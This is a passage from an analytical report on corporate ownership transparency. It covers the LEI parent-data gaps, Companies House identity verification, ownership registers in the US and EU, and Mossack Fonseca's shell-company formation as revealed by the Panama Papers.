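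| Fall relative to insurers | 2.72 percentage points, or about a quarter of haven subsidiaries | 32.5 percent |
| Type of haven | Small or secretive | Small or secretive |
| Banks that reduced most | Those with high reputational risk | Those with low reputational risk |

Either result is plausible, since banks with bad press might fear more of it and banks with a clean record might have more to lose. The data have supported each explanation in turn, so the reputation finding deserves little weight. The finding about small, secretive havens is more consistent, but even the overall decline is disputed. Eberhartinger and colleagues acknowledge that Brown (2020) and Aliprandi and colleagues (2021) found no reduction in European banks' use of havens after the same reform.

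### Why scrutiny had opposite effects on the lists

During a period of public criticism, American companies shortened their subsidiary lists while British companies completed theirs. The size threshold probably explains most of the difference. The SEC exempts insignificant subsidiaries, so a short American list is not in itself evidence of a breach. The British rule had no threshold, so if a company promised a full list and attached nothing, anyone who obtained the filing could see the breach. ActionAid could therefore give the registry 49 names without estimating any subsidiary's size.

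Enforcement consisted largely of letters, which worked because the recipients had no legal argument for refusing, whereas an American company could answer a similar letter by citing the exemption. The penalties cannot explain why companies complied. According to the newspaper report that Murphy reproduced, a director faced a fine of up to £1,000 and then up to £100 a day, which is trivial for a FTSE 100 company, and Accountancy Age noted in 2011 that the authorities had never used these powers.

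US law often let a company stop naming an embarrassing subsidiary, whereas a British company had to close or sell the subsidiary to shorten its list legally. The campaigns also differed. ActionAid demanded the lists themselves, while much of the American criticism was about offshore tax arrangements, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the threshold.

### Whether the business moved elsewhere

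A name can disappear from a list because the company closed or because the group stopped reporting it. Shaxson, in *Public pressure works*, considered whether the British campaign had merely made companies hide their haven activity, and answered that UK law requires them to disclose every subsidiary. That is weak reassurance, because half the FTSE 100 had been ignoring that law. The bank researchers likewise treated any subsidiary missing from the audited accounts as gone. They did not search registries for the missing companies, whereas Gramlich and Whiteaker-Poe did so for Google and Oracle.

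Even when a group really closes a company, the company's business may continue elsewhere. If a bank closes a Cayman company that holds €2 billion of loans and transfers the loans to an existing subsidiary in Ireland, the bank has one fewer company in small havens and no more anywhere else, but the income is still in a low-tax country. The bank study found no sign that groups formed extra companies in larger havens to replace the ones they closed, but it could not detect transfers to existing subsidiaries.

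Tax rates are more informative, because moving profit between two equally low-tax countries would not raise a group's overall rate. If the estimates hold despite doubts about the comparison group, the British results therefore suggest that some companies gave up tax planning rather than relocating it. For banks, the studies that Eberhartinger and colleagues review have conflicting results. Joshi and colleagues (2020) found no robust rise in effective tax rates after country-by-country reporting began, Overesch and Wolff (2021) found one only at banks with operations in tax havens, and Brown (2020) found that banks' rates fell relative to insurers'.

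## The Legal Entity Identifier and its missing parents

American and British subsidiary lists start from a parent and name the companies below it. In the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) database, each entity with a code instead reports which company consolidates it. Public authorities set up the system after the 2008 financial crisis to answer three questions, which *Taking the Next Step* (Wolf, 2016) lists as who is who, who owns whom and who owns what. By mid-2026 almost every registrant had answered the question about its parents, but only about one in 25 had named a parent that a user could look up.

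### Issuing and renewing a code

An entity applies for a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) through one of about 40 issuers, such as Bloomberg or the London Stock Exchange. It supplies its official name, registered address and country of formation, known as Level 1 data, and the issuer checks these against a public source, usually the company register. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), based in Switzerland, runs the system and publishes the records for free. The Regulatory Oversight Committee, a group of public authorities from more than 40 countries, sets the system's policies.

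By the end of June 2026, issuers had fully corroborated the Level 1 data of 87.9 percent of LEIs, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). A fund or trust with no duty to file in a local register can lack full corroboration simply because the issuer has no official record to check its data against.

Entities are supposed to renew their LEIs each year, when the issuer checks the data again. An LEI that isn't renewed lapses. Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, insisted in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* that a lapsed LEI is not invalid. It still identifies the same entity, but nobody has recently confirmed its address or parent.

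### Naming a parent, or a reason for naming none

Level 2 data, which issuers began collecting in May 2017, covers an entity's direct and ultimate parents. Euronext, the stock exchange operator, defines the direct parent as the lowest-level company whose consolidated accounts include the entity, and the ultimate parent as the highest-level one. If A consolidates B and B consolidates C, C's direct parent is B and its ultimate parent is A. If B prepares no consolidated accounts, A is both the direct and the ultimate parent, and B does not appear in C's record.

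Issuers verify these links from public documents where they can. GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* mentions regulatory filings and the subsidiary lists in audited accounts. The database therefore partly depends on the lists that companies publish elsewhere. When a US group leaves a subsidiary out of Exhibit 21, issuers have one fewer document they can use to confirm the link.

An entity must provide parent information to obtain or renew a code, but it may give a reason for naming no parent. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* sets out five permitted reasons, called reporting exceptions:

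| Reason | What it means | Does a parent company exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural persons | People control the entity, with no company in between that counts as a parent | Not under the definition |
| No known person | Nobody is known to control the entity, for example because its shares are widely held | No |
| Non-consolidating | Other legal entities control it, but they do not have to prepare consolidated accounts | Yes, but outside the definition |
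| No LEI | The parent has not agreed to obtain a code | Yes, but the record does not identify it |
| Non-public | An obstacle prevents publication of the relationship | The record does not settle this |

"Non-public" replaced five narrower reasons in March 2022. Two concerned legal restrictions, two concerned possible harm from disclosure, and one covered a parent that had not consented. Combining them made the reasons simpler to use, but outsiders can no longer distinguish a company whose national law forbids disclosure from one whose parent prefers to stay unnamed. The record has a field for the relevant law, but the entity can leave it blank.

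The committee also ended a pilot that had collected details of parents without LEIs and shared them only with regulators. According to A-Team Insight's *Regulatory Oversight Committee of the LEI Revises Policy on Level 2 Data*, the pilot had roughly doubled the parent information available to regulators, but the committee decided that removing duplicates and other errors would cost more than the data was worth.

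### Why so few parents are visible

GLEIF's quarterly report for April to June 2026 gives these shares:

| What the entity reported | Direct parent | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
| A parent with an LEI | 4% | 4% |
| A parent without an LEI | 4% | 4% |
| No parent under the definition | 89% | 88% |
| Non-public | 3% | 4% |

GLEIF says that 3.23 million entities, or 99 percent of the LEI population, had reported parent information. (The same number is 96 percent of the 3.36 million records in its June data.) GLEIF's later *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026), for August, counts 94 percent of records as having complete parent information and 4 percent as having a parent relationship. A record can be complete without a parent relationship because "no parent" counts as a complete answer.

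The 89 percent does not measure concealment. If a baker owns her company directly, "natural persons" is the correct answer when it applies for an LEI. A listed company with thousands of small shareholders can correctly answer "no known person".

Investment funds often have no consolidating parent either, since they belong to many investors. The database also records fund relationships, which about 159,000 entities had reported by June. Two-thirds of these relationships connected a fund to the company that manages it, and most of the rest connected a sub-fund to an umbrella fund. A user can therefore often find a fund's manager even when the fund reports no parent.

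Some of the 89 percent do have corporate owners, because the figure includes entities that reported the "non-consolidating" exception. It may also include entities that chose the wrong reason or gave a false one. The quarterly report doesn't divide the 89 percent by reason, but GLEIF's downloadable file records the reason for each entity. A researcher could use it to at least separate companies owned by individuals from those with non-consolidating owners.

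The gaps that entities openly acknowledge are easier to measure. About 7 percent of entities either had a direct parent without an LEI or called the relationship non-public, while users could identify the direct parent of 4 percent. Only about half of the entities that acknowledged a consolidating parent had a visible link to it.

New registrations have barely changed this. In *Transforming Data into Opportunities*, Manolova (2025), who leads GLEIF's data quality team, reported that 2,892,126 records had complete parent information in October 2025 and 135,451 had a parent relationship. By August 2026, the first number had risen by almost 319,000 and the second by fewer than 6,000. The whole database then had about 141,000 records with a parent relationship, not many more than the 130,000 subsidiaries the OECD had matched to just 500 multinationals.

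Most of the visible groups are also just pairs of companies, since about two-thirds of the direct parents in the quarterly report had only one child in the database.

### Weak links and lapsed codes

Issuers had fully corroborated 51.2 percent of the direct-parent links and partially corroborated another 6.2 percent. The remaining 42.6 percent were based only on what the entity reported. Those links may well be correct, since a private group may publish nothing that would confirm them. These percentages cover only parents with LEIs, and GLEIF gives no equivalent figure for the far more numerous statements that no parent exists.

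Manolova describes automated checks for circular ownership, for legal forms that cannot consolidate other companies, and for ownership chains whose members report different ultimate parents. Users can also challenge records, and in August 2026 issuers closed 3,990 challenges and changed the data in 2,750. Neither method is good at finding omissions. If a subsidiary reports that individuals own it, and no public document contradicts this, the record can pass every check. GLEIF reported an average data quality score of 99.99 out of 100 for August. That score therefore measures how well records follow GLEIF's rules, not how much of the world's corporate structure they cover.

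Many records are also out of date. At the end of June, 62 percent of active LEIs (1,926,977 out of 3,106,013) were in good standing, meaning that their registration was current. Renewal varies greatly by country. The quarterly report ranks jurisdictions with at least 1,000 LEIs:

| Highest renewal | Rate | Highest non-renewal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 89.8% | China | 97.8% |
| Finland | 82.1% | Belize | 79.6% |
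| India | 78.5% | Russia | 71.4% |
| Germany | 74.4% | Seychelles | 68.7% |
| Liechtenstein | 71.4% | Thailand | 65.6% |

A high lapse rate can have causes other than secrecy. China's rate is higher than those of Belize and Seychelles, both well-known offshore centres, but the reason is probably mundane. LEI Worldwide, a vendor of LEI services, attributes it to a single large wave of registrations that few entities kept up. It attributes India's low rate to the central bank's rules, which tie the code to continuing bank business, so a lapse has immediate consequences. The United States has a high rate for a country with so much financial regulation. In August 2026, 56.6 percent of its LEIs had lapsed, according to a count by the consultancy Tesseract Academy in *Forty-five days before the LEI becomes the US entity standard* (2026).

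Since April 2024 GLEIF has combined renewal and parent reporting in its Policy Conformity Flag. According to RapidLEI's *LEI Statistics*, a record is "conforming" if the entity has renewed on time and has either reported both parents or given accepted reasons for not doing so. Manolova gives a conformity level of 89.62 percent for October 2025. This figure probably refers to parent reporting alone. It can't be the share of all LEIs that met both conditions, because far fewer were current.

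GLEIF promotes the conformity flag as a measure of corporate transparency, but it is a weak one. A company that renews on time can be conforming even if it reports both parents as non-public, while a company that names both parents is non-conforming if it misses its renewal.

### Control outside consolidated accounts

The Regulatory Oversight Committee knew that accounting consolidation was an imperfect test of control. As Wolf explains, it chose accounting rules because they apply to financial and non-financial companies alike, are fairly comparable across countries, and come with regular checks by auditors. It left other forms of ownership and control for later phases. The accounting rules also have a different purpose, to inform investors about a business that is expected to continue.

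The largest gap is that Level 2 data does not name individual owners. If one investor directly owns five companies, each with an LEI, all five can truthfully report "natural persons", and the database will show five unconnected companies. Level 2 data therefore cannot replace a register of beneficial owners.

A joint venture also has no parent for LEI purposes if two companies own half each and neither consolidates it, even though they control it together. The same applies to a tax-saving company that an investment fund reports at fair value instead of consolidating.

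Because Level 2 data is based on accounting consolidation rather than share ownership, it should include financing vehicles that a company controls through contracts and consolidates. A database based on majority ownership would miss them.

### Companies that never need a code

An entity usually gets an LEI because a regulator or a bank asks for one. LEI Worldwide (2026) lists rules that mention the code, with 122 entries for the European Union, 60 for the United States and 29 for the United Kingdom. Some of these rules only recommend the code or accept it as one identifier among several. A company that holds patents, owns a warehouse or does nothing may fall under none of them, and then it has little reason to pay for a code and renew it every year.

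A rise in LEIs is a poor measure of how many companies are being formed, because a twenty-year-old company that obtains its first LEI today counts as a new registration. The quarterly report attributes recent LEI growth in India, Latvia and Lithuania mainly to regulation, and growth in Brazil and the United Arab Emirates mainly to the market activities of local issuers.

US coverage may improve because nine federal agencies have adopted common data standards that include the LEI, effective 1 October 2026 (SEC, *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards*, 2024). The rule does not change any reporting requirement by itself. GLEIF says each agency has up to two years to write the standards into its own rules.

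Tesseract Academy found that all 981,355 records in the SEC's register of filers had a field for an LEI, but only 773 of the fields contained anything, and some of those contained telephone numbers. Apple's field was empty, although Apple has had an LEI since 2012. Researchers therefore can't use this register to tell which filers have LEIs, and have to match most companies to their LEI records by other means.

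### A group of ten companies

In an invented group of ten companies, Maple plc is a listed parent with widely held shares, Maple Trading Ltd buys currency derivatives, and Maple Finance BV issues bonds. Only these three need LEIs. Maple Europe BV, one of the other seven, prepares consolidated accounts for the companies below it.

```
ACTUAL GROUP

Maple plc [LEI]
├── Maple Trading Ltd [LEI]
├── Maple Retail Ltd
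│   └── Maple Property Ltd
├── Maple Patents Ltd
└── Maple Europe BV
    ├── Maple Finance BV [LEI]
    ├── Maple Logistics GmbH
    ├── Maple Services SARL
    └── Maple Dormant BV
```

```
GROUP IN THE LEI DATABASE

Maple plc (parents: no known person)
├── direct and ultimate parent of Maple Trading Ltd
└── ultimate parent of Maple Finance BV
    (direct parent: no LEI)
```

Seven of the ten companies are missing, along with eight of the nine direct ownership links. The connection between Maple Finance and Maple plc is correct but omits the company between them. Yet parent reporting is 100 percent complete, because all three registrants have answered both questions. If they renew on time, all three records will be conforming.

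Maple could form 50 more companies like Maple Dormant without changing the second diagram. The diagram could also lose a link without any change in ownership. If Maple Trading switched both its answers to "non-public", its record would remain complete, but a user could no longer connect it to the group.

A board could use the database to look for companies missing from its records. For instance, if a bank's country managers form companies without telling head office, the bank could search for its own LEI and find any companies that named it as their parent. The search would miss companies that have no LEI or that gave a reason for not naming a parent.

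## Companies House and the accuracy of company registries

LEI issuers check applicants against company registries, so a false address in a registry can enter the LEI database as fully corroborated data. The risk was considerable in Britain because, until March 2024, Companies House had little power to question what companies told it. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 let it reject and remove information, and since 18 November 2025 directors and owners have had to prove who they are. Nearly nine in ten companies had complied by the end of the one-year transition. The checks make invented people much rarer on the register but do not establish who actually runs a company.

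### Recording what companies said

A traditional company registry gives each new company a number, stores the documents the company submits, and lets anyone read them. Its staff check that forms are complete but rely on the people who sign them for their accuracy.

Sheldon (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Identity Verification*, notes that anyone in the world could form a British company and file documents under a fictitious name. *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. Joke names like these are easy to spot, but a stolen name is harder to detect because it belongs to a real person, who may not know about the directorship. Fraudsters can also register a company at a stranger's home or at an office they have never rented.

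False accounts can make an empty company look substantial. National Law Review's *Cleaning House* describes five companies that the High Court shut down for filing false and sometimes forged accounts. The companies claimed turnovers of up to £642 million but had no genuine business. A supplier who looked one of them up on an official website before granting credit would have seen what looked like a large firm.

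### Powers to query and remove filings

Since 4 March 2024, Companies House has been able to query information that looks wrong, reject filings, remove false material and share data with law enforcement. It challenged 100,400 companies in the first year, according to *Companies House Claims New Powers Are Yielding "Real-world Impact"* (Rocca, 2025). The challenges covered 82,600 registered office addresses and 66,900 company officers' addresses. Companies House also rejected 10,200 suspicious applications while trying out different checks.

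When a company has no right to use its registered address, the registrar can replace it with a default address at Companies House. This protects the householder but gives many unrelated companies the same address, which is another source of false links in an entity graph.

The National Law Review reports that the registrar had removed 151,000 misused registered office addresses by spring 2026, equivalent to 2.7 percent of the about 5.5 million companies on the register. This is not an error rate, because the removals took place over two years, some of the companies have probably since closed, and nobody knows how many false addresses the registrar missed. Measuring the error rate would require independently checking the records of a random sample of companies.

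In later figures too, a rise could mean more abuse or only more searching for it. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports over 138,000 actions against abuse between April and October 2026, affecting 73,000 corporate bodies. The registrar is aiming for 225,000 actions by the end of March 2027.

The best-known percentages describe the kinds of abuse, not how common abuse is. According to Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026), about half of the abuse relates to fraud and another quarter to illicit finance, such as money laundering and sanctions evasion. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, may provide an independent assessment. Its *Reforms to Companies House* sets out a study of whether the reforms are improving the register's quality and reliability.

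### How identity verification works

The identity rules cover directors, members of limited liability partnerships, and people with significant control (PSCs). A PSC is usually someone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, can appoint most of its board, or otherwise has significant influence over it. The PSC register is Britain's public record of beneficial owners.

Verification has two steps. A person proves their identity through GOV.UK One Login, the government's free online service, or through an authorised corporate service provider, such as an accountant supervised under anti-money-laundering rules. They then receive a personal code and use it to link their verified identity to each role they hold, so a director of six companies needs one identity check but must link the code six times.

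The deadlines depend on the role, as Companies House (2025) explained when the rules began. New directors must verify their identity before they can form a company or join a board. Existing directors had until their company's next confirmation statement, the annual filing confirming that its details are up to date. These statements fell due on different dates through the year to 17 November 2026. Existing PSCs who were not directors had a 14-day window starting on the first day of their month of birth.

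The rules changed the register before they took effect. In the week before 18 November 2025, Companies House accepted 18,500 director changes, 68 percent more than at the same time in 2024. Between then and the end of March, it received 139,000 applications to strike companies off, up 24 percent on a year earlier. Companies House thinks the rules prompted people to review their details. Some people may have left to avoid the check, and others may have been removing directors who had resigned years before. Anyone looking only at the data would have seen a burst of changes in ownership and control, many of which may have happened much earlier.

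### The result of the deadline

Figures from before the deadline look alarming partly because they measure different things:

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 3.74 million | Appointments linked to a verified identity |
| 31 March | Over 750,000 | Default letters sent |
| May | 983,000 | Non-compliance letters sent since November 2025 |
| End of June | 55% and 42% | Directors and PSCs who had confirmed their verified identity |
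| 11 November | 88.1% | Companies that had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement |
| 11 November | 85.55% | Appointments verified, out of those due |

Companies House gave Spotlight on Corruption the figure of 983,000 letters in response to a freedom of information request. It fits the registrar's published total of more than 750,000 by the end of March. Spotlight on Corruption says the number of letters is equivalent to almost a fifth of all companies, but the share in default may be lower because a company may have received more than one letter. Many recipients could also have complied soon afterwards.

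The June percentages come from *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026), written by a manager at Law Debenture, which sells verification services. Geary attributes them to data that Companies House published on 30 July. Companies House (2026) says this quarterly series counts appointments, so "55 percent of directors" probably means 55 percent of directorships. Many of these were not yet due for verification. If the deadlines had been spread evenly over the year, about 62 percent of existing directors would have reached theirs by the end of June.

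Missed paperwork may partly explain the lower figure for PSCs. The accountancy body ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026) explains that someone who is both a director and a PSC must submit the code for each role. Companies House found that people who had already proved their identity easily overlooked the second submission.

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), published the day after the transition ended, says around 90 percent of live companies had complied. A more exact figure from a week earlier was 88.1 percent. ABC Money reports 12.18 million verified appointments, but its separate counts for directors, PSCs and partnership members total slightly less than 12 million. If 12.18 million is 85.55 percent of the appointments due, about 2.1 million were overdue.

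Almost all the remaining companies, 11.4 percent of the total, were on what Companies House calls a pathway to compliance or enforcement. Only 0.5 percent were unaccounted for. The registrar's target is for every company to have met the requirements or be on such a pathway by March 2027. Companies House had therefore reached 99.5 percent of its target before the deadline, even though more than one company in ten was still not compliant. The number of companies that stay on the pathway will be a better test of the reform than this target.

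Enforcement starts with reminders and a default letter, followed by a chance to explain. Penalties so far have been small. ABC Money reports 131 convictions for failing to file a confirmation statement in cases where an unverified identity was an aggravating factor. The fines totalled £32,745, an average of about £250 per conviction.

The first convictions for breaking the identity verification rules came on 16 September 2026. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) describes two directors who had signed accounts while unverified, and a third who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague stay on the board. Their fines ranged from £80 to £307, plus costs. *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026), by the law firm Brodies, notes that an unverified director's decisions remain legally valid.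 As of early November, Brodies knew of no publicised action against a person with significant control (PSC).

Much abuse may remain even when compliance is high. Honest directors have every reason to verify their identities, so fraudulent companies are probably overrepresented among those whose directors have not. The 75,000 corrections to personal data that followed identity checks improved the register, but they came from people who took part.

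### What a verified name proves

A successful check means that someone produced convincing evidence of being the person named. According to official guidance, in a copy kept by govdiff (2025), verification makes impersonation much more difficult "but not impossible". The outside firms that carry out some of the checks are one possible weakness, since Companies House lists complicit service providers among the common forms of register abuse. By the end of March 2026, these firms had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of the total, and Companies House had suspended 74 of the firms and ended the authorisation of 56.

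Even a perfect identity check would not show who controls a company. Suppose a fraudster pays a student £300 to become the director and declared owner of 40 companies. She verifies her identity with her own passport and uses the same verification code for all 40. Her name is real and she agreed to the appointments, but the fraudster has the bank passwords and tells her what to sign. She is a nominee director, meaning she holds the office on someone else's behalf, and the public record may not identify the fraudster.

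Verification still helps, because the registrar can connect all 40 companies to one student, and an investigator can find her and ask who paid her. Before verification, the fraudster could have invented 40 directors. However, the rules do little to slow mass formation, since one verified person can direct any number of companies.

The check is less informative for subsidiaries of large groups, whose registered controller is often a parent company instead of a person. Companies House has not yet extended verification to the officers of those parent companies, or to companies that serve as directors. Checks on those who file documents for companies will not begin before November 2027, according to Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026), so the person or AI agent that submits a form can still go unchecked.

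Identity verification also does not show a board what its managers are doing, since a manager can verify their identity honestly and still form a subsidiary without telling head office.

Since 2025, people have been able to apply to Companies House to hide their signatures, occupations, most home addresses and the day of their birth. This protects them from identity theft, but it also removes details that a researcher could use to tell apart two people with the same name.

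### Ownership registers in the United States and the European Union

The US Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN had expected about 32 million existing companies to file. The reports were never public, but law enforcement agencies could obtain them, as could banks that had a customer's consent and needed the reports for checks required by law.

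In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still had to report, and they did not have to name owners who were US persons. The exemption changed little for journalists and researchers, who already had no access to the reports, but the authorities lost a potential source of information on millions of domestic shell companies.

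The Act would have revealed little about the structure of large groups even without the exemption. It had never covered listed companies or operating companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, more than $5 million in US revenue and an American office. Their wholly owned subsidiaries were also exempt, so a large group could have formed hundreds of US subsidiaries without reporting any of them.

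A 2018 EU directive required member states to let anyone see who owned a company. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022 in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify serious interference with owners' privacy, but held that public access went further than strictly necessary. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days.

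The judgment still allowed access for people with a legitimate interest in the information, including journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering. The EU wrote this into a new anti-money-laundering directive in 2024. Journalists, campaigners and academics who work on financial crime qualify for access without having to justify each company search. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the access rules into national law. The directive also requires member states to give registers the power to check ownership information, including by inspecting a company's premises. Inspections go further than an identity check because inspectors could look for evidence of who controls the company.

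A reporter tracing a group through London, Luxembourg and Delaware would therefore have different access to ownership information in each place. She could look up the English company's declared controllers online for free. In Luxembourg she would first have to show that her work concerned financial crime. A Delaware limited liability company does not have to name its owners when it registers with the state, so she might need a court case or a leak to find them.

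## Mossack Fonseca and the mass production of shell companies

One such leak, the Panama Papers of 2016, came from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that formed companies for other people's clients. Its internal files recorded information that offshore registries did not publish, such as who had ordered a company and sometimes who owned it. The files also help explain why unrelated companies can look connected in public records. A firm that forms companies in bulk may give thousands of them the same address or director and register many on the same day.

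### How the firm formed companies

A formation firm, also called a corporate service provider, registers companies for clients by filing the documents and paying the registry's fee. Many firms also rent out office addresses and supply people to act as directors or shareholders. The broadcaster VOA describes Mossack Fonseca as the fifth-largest provider of offshore services.

Mossack Fonseca seldom dealt with the eventual owner of a company. According to The Guardian's *The transfer of wealth* (2016), it mostly took instructions from intermediaries, usually accountants, lawyers, banks and trust companies. A rich customer would ask a bank for a company, and the bank would order it from Mossack Fonseca. Carvajal, Cabra and colleagues count more than 14,000 of these intermediaries in *Explore the Panama Papers Key Figures*. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2016)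 found in the files that banks alone set up nearly 15,600 companies through the firm. HSBC and its affiliates set up more than 2,300 of them, and UBS more than 1,100.

Formation firms also sell ready-made companies, often called shelf companies, which they register before they have a buyer. A buyer in 2015 could therefore own a company registered in 2005, and its age would not show how long the buyer had been in business. Ramón Fonseca, one of the founders of Mossack Fonseca, compared his firm to a car factory that is not responsible for what drivers do with the cars.

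After forming a company, Mossack Fonseca usually stayed on as its registered agent, the local office that receives a company's official letters and deals with the registry. The firm kept passport copies, correspondence with the intermediary and any record of the owner in its private files. According to ICIJ, the firm opened a branch in the British Virgin Islands in 1987, a few years after the territory passed a law letting people form companies without publicly disclosing owners or directors.

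### Counting 214,488 entities

ICIJ found 214,488 entities in the files, spread over 21 jurisdictions. VOA reproduces its figures for the ten largest:

| Jurisdiction | Companies |
|---|---|
| British Virgin Islands | 113,648 |
| Panama | 48,360 |
| Bahamas | 15,915 |
| Seychelles | 15,182 |
| Niue | 9,611 |
| Samoa | 5,307 |
| Anguilla | 3,253 |
| Nevada | 1,260 |
| Hong Kong | 452 |
| United Kingdom | 148 |

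These ten places account for more than 99 percent of the total. Niue, a Pacific island with about 1,000 people, had more than nine Mossack Fonseca companies per resident.

The totals are cumulative from 1977 to 2015, and most of the companies were no longer active by the end of that period. In May 2016 the firm had about 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, roughly a quarter of the number in the table, and about 10,500 in Panama, roughly a fifth. Carvajal and colleagues explain that people rarely close an offshore company formally and instead let it go inactive or stop paying its fees until the registry strikes it off. Anyone measuring growth from such records therefore needs each company's end date as well as its formation date, because a running total of formations can never fall.

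### Owners the firm could not identify

A 2015 internal audit found that Mossack Fonseca knew the real owners of just 204 of the 14,086 companies it had formed in Seychelles. Many of those companies were probably long inactive, since the firm had only 5,379 active ones there the following April. But ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm’s Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*, based on a second leak, reports that in May 2016 the firm also could not identify the owners of more than 70 percent of its active companies in the British Virgin Islands or 75 percent of those in Panama.

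Staff spent the following months asking intermediaries for names. A Swiss adviser who acted for 80 companies replied that one client had disappeared. The firm's lawyer said that its clients were the lawyers, bankers and accountants, not the end users, and that it had always known what the rules required it to know about owners.

The owners generally knew what they owned, so these companies were opaque mainly to outsiders, including the firm that had formed them. Many of their boards consisted of nominee directors. A nominee is formally one of the company's principals but may not know who owns it or what it does. The owner has arranged this deliberately and still controls the company, so a board's ignorance is not enough to show that an organization has escaped everyone's control.

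### Testing the industry by email

Findley, Nielson and Sharman had already tested the wider industry for gaps like those at Mossack Fonseca, in an experiment reported in *Global Shell Games*. In rounds that began in 2010, they sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 formation providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company and valued confidentiality. They asked the price in every email, and in nearly all of them they also asked which identity documents the provider needed.

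The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to find out who owns a company. Findley and colleagues argue that this works only if the provider collects proof of identity. They counted a provider as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of government-issued photo ID, such as a passport.

Among the providers that replied, 22 percent asked for no identity document, and another 26 percent asked for something weaker than a certified copy. The rest asked for a certified copy or refused the business.

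The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. The main results for the international sample, which included only 63 US providers, are percentages of all enquiries, including those that nobody answered:

| Version of the email | Asked for no documents | Asked for certified documents |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant from a low-risk country, such as Norway | 8.7% | 18.9% |
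| Consultant from a country with high perceived corruption, working in government procurement | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Consultant from a country associated with terrorism, working for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Low-risk consultant who mentioned the FATF rules | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Low-risk consultant who also mentioned penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Low-risk consultant who offered to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% |

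Providers were no less willing to form an anonymous company when the customer posed an obvious corruption risk, and they asked for certified documents less often. They did make fewer anonymous offers in response to the version of the inquiry that suggested terrorism. Findley and colleagues also conclude that many providers can be bribed to break the rules, but their evidence is mixed. When the customer offered extra money, fewer providers asked for certified documents. The share that asked for nothing also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

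About half of the international providers and more than three-quarters of those in a separate US sample never answered. Most of this silence had little to do with caution about suspicious customers, because when the researchers sent the silent providers a harmless note asking whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that too.

Providers in tax havens were less likely than those in rich countries to offer a company without asking for documents. A customer would have had to contact about 25 providers in tax havens for each such offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 8 in rich ones. This seems inconsistent with Mossack Fonseca's records. One possible explanation is that the experiment tested how providers treat a stranger who writes to them directly, whereas Mossack Fonseca took most of its orders from banks and lawyers and relied on them to know the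 customer. The researchers also never bought a company, so they could not tell whether a provider would have asked for more documents after making an offer.

### The experiment ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 enquiries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the two rounds in a preliminary conference paper:

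| Outcome, as a share of enquiries | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| No documents required | 8.7% | 10% |
| Some identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Certified documents required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |

Full compliance fell by almost half, although refusals rose. The two groups of providers were not the same, because the researchers searched more thoroughly the second time and some firms, including Mossack Fonseca, had left the industry. The researchers therefore conclude only that a decade of new rules brought no visible improvement. They note that the main reform of the period, public registers of beneficial owners, did not require proof of identity. Both rounds took place before Companies House began verifying directors and owners.

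### Many companies at one address

Delaware requires every company formed there to have a registered agent with an address in the state. Many of these companies do all their business elsewhere and pay an agent in Wilmington to provide that address. One office can be the legal address of thousands of unrelated companies, even if none of them has done anything wrong. Findley and colleagues note that the largest wholesalers in the formation business each support tens of thousands of companies.

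A shared agent can also connect companies involved in a scandal. Argentine prosecutors linked 123 Nevada companies to a corruption case involving an associate of former presidents Néstor and Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. Mossack Fonseca had formed all 123 companies, and they probably shared the address of its Las Vegas office. Because they had the same agent, investigators could seek records on all of them from one firm, and a US legal action did so.

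In sworn testimony quoted by ICIJ (2016), co-founder Jürgen Mossack said that the firm and the Las Vegas office "do not have a parent-subsidiary relationship" and that the firm did not control the office. According to the internal records, however, the firm controlled the office's bank account, and the firm's two founders and another official owned the entire office. Because the owners were individuals rather than a company, a database of corporate parents could have missed the connection even if every entry was accurate.

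The type of address matters more than the number of companies there. Five hundred companies are normal at a licensed agent's office but need an explanation at a terraced house. An analyst using this trace first needs a list of known agents' offices, so that a program does not treat all of an agent's clients as one corporate group.

### One person on thousands of boards

An office worker at Mossack Fonseca who earned about $900 a month sat on the boards of 10,969 companies over several decades, according to the Miami Herald's *Did this Panama Papers housekeeper really direct a North Korean arms deal?*. Two colleagues held 10,544 and 5,296 directorships. If an entity graph linked every pair of companies that shared a director, the first employee alone would create about 60 million links. Most would connect companies with nothing else in common except their formation firm.

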